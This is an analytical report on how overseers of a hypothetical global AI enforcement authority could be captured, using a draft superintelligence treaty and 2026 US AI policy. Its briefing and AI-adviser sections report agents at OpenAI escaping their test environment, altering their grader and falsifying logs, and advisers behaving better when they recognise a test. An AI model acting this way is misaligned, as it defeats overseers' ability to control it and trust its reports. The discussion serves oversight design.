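The cases also involve different kinds of capture. The Joint Committee came to share the aims of the programme it oversaw, whereas one of UNSCOM's own members used the commission for another purpose, partly without its knowledge. An overseer who checked only whether UNSCOM had grown too friendly with Iraq or too attached to its own budget would have missed this.

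A board that has come to favour the authority it oversees would probably defend the authority's mistakes whichever country they hurt, while a board controlled by a powerful member would probably be strict with that member's rivals and lenient with its friends. A researcher could look for the second pattern by comparing how similar violations were treated in different countries, provided the authority published enough about them.

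Protecting against one kind of capture can make the other more likely. Blix's rules kept governments at a distance by giving permanent UN staff control of the information, but such control would also make it easier for the staff to mislead their own board. Giving every member's delegates full access to the files would help the board check the staff, but some of those delegates would probably be spies.

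## Which mechanisms would be stronger in a global AI enforcement authority

No global AI enforcement authority exists, so how its overseers would behave has to be inferred from published proposals, American practice in 2026, and the older cases. The proposals show who might hold the authority's secrets and who might check it, and American practice shows how one government has handled secrets about AI. The authority's work would be as technical as the Atomic Energy Commission's, and it would rely on intelligence from governments with their own plans, as the Iraq inspectors did.

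### What the authority would do

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe AI developers are not on track to make such systems safe.

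Under the draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Governments would have to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities that inspectors can watch. Nobody could train a new model using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

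One division of the technical body would control research. It would label some work on training methods and chips "controlled", meaning governments must monitor it, and other work "prohibited", meaning nobody may do, publish or teach it. Another division would collect intelligence from governments and reports from whistleblowers. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, other members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

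The Council would appoint the technical body's head, set its budget and have a veto over its decisions. The draft lists no other organs, so there would be no court, inspector general or parliament independent of both. Other member governments would meet at a review conference every three years, and the Council could invite some of them to its debates and show them secret material. These invited governments, and the national legislators who oversee the Council members' own spy agencies, would be the nearest equivalents to a senator on an intelligence committee.

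Suppose the technical body reports that a warehouse in a small country holds 4,000 undeclared AI chips and is training a prohibited model. The Council invites a delegate from a third country to advise on whether to punish the small country's government. The delegate's country has no spy satellites and no leading AI company.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a very different system, with no central authority. Each AI company would publish the name of a person who answers for every major decision, and admit an independent supervisor who can halt dangerous work. Companies, investors and governments would each use their own influence and watch one another. A company could begin alone by publishing its records, and contracts and laws would come later. Outsiders could inspect much more under this system, but it would not require anyone to slow down and could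 not stop a government's secret project. A global authority could still adopt its rules on records, including one that lets officials classify a record's contents but never its existence.

### Four kinds of secret

| Secret | Example | When outsiders could safely see it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The name of an engineer who reported hidden chips | When the engineer is out of danger |
| Firms' business | A company's training code and data | When the product is out of date |
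| Weaknesses in enforcement | A kind of chip that inspectors cannot track | When inspectors can track it |
| Dangerous methods | A way to train a powerful model on far fewer chips | Not while the ban lasts |

Intelligence agencies and nuclear inspectors already keep secrets of the first three kinds. The fourth, a training method, resembles the design of a nuclear weapon but may be easier to use, because the hardware it requires could be cheap. The draft would let anyone run up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Those chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would shorten the two years to about 14 weeks.

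Outsiders have usually found out eventually what national agencies did, because files become less sensitive with age. Records about dangerous AI methods might never be safe to release, since Scher and colleagues expect the ban to last for decades if necessary. If the research division prohibited a harmless technique that could have improved medical AI, the people best able to show the mistake could not publish their argument. An overseer who had approved the decision would have little reason to fear exposure.

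Disclosing a weakness in enforcement can be both dangerous and embarrassing, so overseers would struggle to tell why inspectors had kept it secret. If inspectors lost track of 5,000 chips, for example, announcing the loss would help smugglers and humiliate the inspectors. A deadline for repairing each weakness and then publishing it would help overseers tell the two reasons apart.

The draft would require a government that used force to state publicly what it had attacked and why, as soon as security allowed. The head of the technical body could also publish detailed results of tests on AI models, but only after judging that this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction, not simply to let the public check the authority's work.

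### American practice in 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), an order President Trump signed in June 2026, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The order led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews advanced AI models before their release. It provides for classifying both the tests of models' hacking abilities and the threshold for which models the framework covers, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model meets the threshold (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

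Keeping such tests secret makes sense, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But the White House also withheld the framework itself, which the order had not classified. An official told Axios that a lack of classification did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would get the details, so researchers, allies and policymakers outside the process had to guess. People briefed on the framework said it excluded open models and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art", a term that helps decide which models it covers (Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026).

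The government finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued federal agencies (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). The agencies soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). More than two dozen groups from the left and the right also asked for its release (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). In October, two Democratic senators were still asking how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). A week later, Conner (*The Many Open Questions About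 the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026) found it unclear even whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Secrecy spread from the tests, where it had a clear purpose, to the rules around them, and it left the AI companies under review better informed than most of the people who might check the reviewers. This doesn't prove that the companies captured anyone. People who wanted to check the reviewers could at least sue and write letters, but a global authority could probably ignore a lawsuit like Protect Democracy's, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. Publication might also be harder to win, because the draft treaty requires the United States and China to agree on every new step the Council takes.

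The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, may have lost some independence too. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two unnamed former officials who said the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared officials would soften its findings to please the industry, while others hoped closeness to the president would bring it more money. If the former officials are right, this is political control of an evaluator, but it would count as capture only if the companies had helped bring it about.

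The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They would depend less on what companies chose to tell them, but they would spend every day among company staff. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised in September to admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome that promise but object that these evaluators could warn or publish but not stop anything.

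These bodies and proposals are all national, and none involves policing a worldwide ban. They are better evidence of how officials treat secrets about AI than of how overseers respond.

### Briefings

Overseers depend on briefings when they have no other way to learn the facts. The United States and China would depend on them less than any Senate committee does. Under the draft, both would receive, unfiltered, everything the technical body received or produced, and each would run its own intelligence effort to check whether countries were complying.

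The delegate in the warehouse case would be much worse off than a senator. The Council would choose what evidence the delegate saw. The delegate might see a satellite image of heat rising from the roof and wonder whether an ordinary data centre would look the same, but only the technical body and the two great powers would have the rest of the evidence. National legislators could also be denied information. Scher and colleagues suggest that the research division could adopt a rule common among intelligence services, under which nobody may pass on shared information without the supplier's permission. They acknowledge that this rule can apply even to oversight bodies.

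Governments could build their own expertise, but few have gone far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied places that matter to AI policy but have no leading developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and almost every body that evaluated AI lacked the power to act on its findings. Such bodies could help a delegate ask better questions, but they could not enter the warehouse.

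Fear of catastrophe would make a slanted briefing more powerful. Suppose only 5 of every 100 suspected AI projects are real, and the staff want as many accusations accepted as possible because each one justifies their budget. A delegate who thinks ignoring a real project is just as bad as punishing an innocent country will want at least 50% confidence before accepting an accusation. Staff who can choose their tests, as in the earlier persuasion example, could then get 10 accusations accepted, 5 of them false. If the delegate instead thinks ignoring a real project is nine times as bad, 10% confidence will be enough, and the staff could get 50 accepted, 45 of them false.

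The second delegate's position is understandable, because one missed project might kill everyone. But by the delegate's own reckoning, the harm to the 45 innocent countries cancels the benefit of catching the 5 real projects, so the briefings have produced no net benefit. The draft treaty would push members towards the lower standard. It permits necessary and proportionate force on "credible evidence", and it treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as aimed at superintelligence.

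The same fear would help overseers when the staff wanted to hide a failure, because a delegate who missed a hole in the inspections could be among the victims. That is a stronger reason to look closely than the embarrassment a senator risks by missing a flaw in Tidewrack, the invented router programme.

AI systems would probably write many of the briefings. Every government would have to update its register of chips at least every 90 days, and cameras and power meters would add far more data than people could read. An official presenting the results might not know what the software had left out. A system trained to produce briefings that the Council accepted might learn to omit awkward facts without anyone intending it. Such a briefing would mislead overseers as much as a deliberately misleading one, but it would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent.

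An AI system might also deceive its own users. In mid-2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment, altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not recognise its significance until an audit in July. The engineers had full access, so a delegate who saw only a summary would be unlikely to do better.

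Most governments would quite likely depend on briefings more than a Senate committee does, because of who would hold the information. The United States and China would probably depend on them less. The effect of AI briefers is much harder to predict, since they could as easily make briefings more complete as less.

### Selection and clearance

Overseers are vulnerable to capture when someone with an interest in their work can choose, reject or remove them. A global authority would involve many more such people than a national agency does. No country would accept another's security checks, so each government would want a say over who saw its secrets. If each government independently rejected 10% of candidates, 81% would pass with two governments, but only 35% with ten. Those who passed would tend to be people whom no government found troublesome.

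The draft already gives countries some of this power. A team sent to inspect a suspicious site would need approval from both the country being inspected and the country that requested the inspection.

The rules for the technical body's head are more mixed. The head would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council could recall the head early. Because the Council acts only by consensus, neither the United States nor China could dismiss the head on its own, which is better protection than American inspectors general have. Renewal would also need both countries' agreement, so a head who wanted a second term would have to avoid offending either. A single longer term would remove that pressure.

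If a treaty created overseers outside the Council, they would need similar protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking of any supervisor "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". They propose paying supervisors from a common fund run by an independent body, much as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors.

Whistleblowers would be safer under the draft than in the United States today. It would cancel any nondisclosure agreement that blocked a protected report, ban retaliation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But its examples of reportable conduct are hidden chips, secret training runs and false declarations. It does not mention officials of the technical body who mislead the Council. Reports would go to the authority itself or to a government, so an employee who thought the warehouse evidence was weak would need a separate channel to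 the overseers.

Pressure through appointments would probably be stronger than in most democracies, but it would come mainly from powerful governments, not from the authority's staff. Confidence in this can only be moderate, because an insecure job does not always make an overseer timid. The UN Ombudsperson has repeatedly disagreed with governments while working on short contracts.

### Socialization

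Few people understand the most advanced AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. The head of one Amazon laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a leading model with a huge budget. The authority, its overseers and the companies they both watched would all recruit from this group. Many of its members would have worked together, and some would hope to do so again. Among the Australian nursing-home inspectors, hope of a future job in the industry mattered more than past employment there.

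The authority's overseers would also share its frightening purpose. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came to believe in nuclear power, and these overseers might believe that the authority's failure would mean extinction. A delegate who questioned the warehouse evidence could seem to be risking everyone's life. Ellsberg's warning would apply especially here, because an overseer who had seen a truly dangerous method might struggle to take seriously a critic who had not.

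National differences would make overseers harder to capture. American and Chinese officials would have different loyalties and strong reasons to distrust one another, and most would eventually go home to careers that did not depend on the authority. But permanent staff and any permanent overseers would be more likely to form a single group. Some overseers might also come to sympathise with AI companies instead of the authority, which would make them too lenient towards the companies and too harsh on the staff.

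The small pool of experts and the shared fear would strengthen socialization, while national rivalry would weaken it. No experiment shows which would matter more, so the overall effect is uncertain. Even for national oversight, the evidence comes mainly from memoirs and from inspectors who handle no secrets.

### Outside advice

A senator cannot ask an engineer about Tidewrack because the agency controls access to it. A delegate overseeing a global authority would face the same obstacle, and the authority would also have power over the engineer's career.

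Under the draft, the research division would see all controlled research and decide whether to prohibit it. It could also interview people who had worked on restricted topics and track where they were employed. Overseers would most want to consult these same people. An engineer who told an overseer that the authority was wrong would be criticising the body that ruled on the engineer's next project. This could make advisers cautious even if the authority never threatened anyone.

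The supply of independent experts would also shrink, because nobody could teach prohibited methods. If 500 people outside the authority understood the most advanced methods when the ban began, and 8% of them retired or lost touch each year, about 217 would remain after ten years. The technical body would keep its own knowledge up to date by reviewing research and testing models. After a few decades it might employ nearly everyone able to say whether a method was dangerous. Any outside critics its overseers consulted would then know less than the body itself.

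Many questions would not require such knowledge. A power engineer could say whether the warehouse gave off as much heat as 4,000 AI chips would, and a customs officer could say whether the shipping papers looked false. Scher and colleagues estimate that about a million people work for the main companies that make AI hardware. Overseers could get a good deal of help by splitting a secret question into parts that are not secret.

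Of the four mechanisms, a global authority would most clearly strengthen this one, at least for questions about dangerous methods. This follows from the powers the draft would give the authority, and would be true even if every official were honest. A treaty that controlled chips but not research would remove much of the problem, but Scher and colleagues argue that it would fail because better methods would steadily reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needed.

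### Rival states as a check

The technical body would face hostile experts with full access to its files, which spy agencies seldom do. The United States and China would both examine everything it had, and each would be keen to catch mistakes that favoured the other.

In the persuasion example, an expert who exposed half of the unsound programmes did not reduce approvals, because the agency could plan for it. Two experts who each exposed half, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would together expose three-quarters and reduce approvals from 60 to about 48. The benefit of a second expert would disappear if both relied on the same faulty sensor.

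This check would also disappear if neither China nor the United States wanted to object. Each might defend a friend against a false accusation, but the government with the warehouse might have no powerful friend. The two might also protect each other. The draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites such as military data centres, and both countries would have many of those. Their rivalry might not last, either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is about American promises not to misuse powerful AI, but its warning that a country's aims can change with its officials applies here too.

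Other governments would therefore need some access of their own. A treaty could reserve a few seats for countries chosen by lot from outside both camps and give them the right to see any evidence behind a proposed punishment.

### Tamper-evident records and published code

When CIA personnel removed documents from the Senate committee's computers in 2010, the committee found out only because its staff noticed. A tamper-evident record would have revealed the removals automatically. In such a record, software gives each entry a short code, called a hash, which it calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If anyone alters or deletes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. Several rival governments could each keep a copy of the latest hash, which would reveal nothing about the contents. The technical body could not then rewrite its files without being caught.

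Such a record would also show how many entries existed. A delegate who had seen 40 of the 52 entries on the warehouse could ask about the other 12, whereas a senator may never learn that a compartment exists.

A hash can prove that nobody has changed an entry since it was made, but not that the entry was true or that staff recorded everything. CIA officers left part of Abu Zubaydah's waterboarding out of their cables when they wrote them, so hashing the cables would not have revealed the omission. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly address this problem for AI agents by proposing that the system monitoring an agent, never the agent itself, should write the record.

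The authority could also publish the software it used to flag suspicious chip clusters, so that people without clearances could search it for errors. Officials at the National Security Agency admitted in 2009 that none of them had fully understood how their phone-records system worked, and outside programmers might have found the problem sooner. But smugglers would study the code too, and overseers would still have to confirm that the authority was running the published version.

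When a rule has to stay secret for a time, officials can add a long random number to it, publish the hash of the two together, and reveal both later. The White House could have done this with the threshold for its AI framework. Outsiders would not have known the threshold until it was revealed, but they could then have checked that nobody had changed it to suit a particular company. These benefits are inferences from how the techniques work, and they depend on overseers who want to use them.

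### AI advisers inside the secure room

Senate staff needed years to work through the CIA's 6.2 million pages on interrogation. An AI adviser could read them far faster and check every briefing against the underlying records for omissions. It would have no clearance to lose and no prospect of a job at the agency. Overseers could also discuss a dangerous method with it without the secret leaving the building, if technicians kept the computer off all networks and erased its memory afterwards. This would ease the shortage of outside advice on dangerous methods, where it is most severe.

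But somebody would have to build the adviser, and almost every candidate would have an interest in the result. A leading AI company would be building a system to judge the rules that bound it. An American or Chinese government laboratory might hide a national bias in the system, and overseers from other countries would have trouble finding it. If the technical body built the adviser, the overseers would again depend on the body they oversee. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator had allowed Boeing to check its own aircraft before two crashes killed 346 people.

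Using several AI advisers from rival developers would help. Overseers could also plant 100 known errors in a set of files and count how many each adviser found, a test that human experts would seldom tolerate. This would measure each adviser's detection rate for planted errors, whereas nobody knows what share of bad programmes a human expert on an intelligence committee would expose.

The measurement could mislead in two ways. An adviser might recognise the test and behave better than usual. This kind of cheating is a practical concern, as shown by the agents that altered their own grading program at OpenAI. Advisers trained on similar data might also miss the same errors, in which case a second adviser would add little.

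The authority could also exploit the overseers' AI adviser. If its staff had a copy, they could privately test thousands of versions of a briefing and present the one that raised the fewest objections. They would learn what the adviser misses in more detail than an agency could with a human adviser. Overseers would need to choose their own system, keep the choice secret and change it often. They would also need to control which files it read, because an adviser that saw only what the technical body had loaded would depend on briefings as much as they did.

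### Whether deadlock or leaks would be worse

Many people would say that capture is the wrong thing to worry about, because an authority that cannot act has no need to win over its overseers. The United States and China agree on little, and under the draft both would have to consent to the inspection of a suspicious site. China could therefore block the inspection of a site on its own territory.

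Between the two great powers, deadlock is probably the greater danger, but it would affect the staff's routine work much less. The technical body would approve techniques, classify research and assess other countries' declarations, and most of these decisions would stand unless the United States or China vetoed them. In an emergency, its head could also change some limits immediately for up to thirty days. A quarrelling Council might have little time to examine these decisions. Overseers can also fail to act when no rival is blocking them. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Switzerland's bank supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years and held broad powers, but had not used the strongest of them by the time the bank collapsed in 2023.

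Leaks are a more serious objection, because nobody could undo the publication of a dangerous method. Scher and colleagues concede that inspections under their treaty could expose sensitive information. But their draft already sends everything to two national governments, so a dozen overseers would add little risk for most secrets, though even a little might be too much for dangerous methods. Two or three examiners could study the method with AI advisers, while the other overseers saw how many techniques the authority had prohibited, how often the examiners had disagreed and how long each review had taken. The delegate could then judge the warehouse evidence without learning how to train the prohibited model.

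The rivalry between the United States and China could paralyse the authority, but it is also the strongest check on the authority's staff. The risk of capture would therefore be greatest if the treaty worked well, because cooperation between the two countries would make it easier both to approve inspections and to accept false accusations against other countries.
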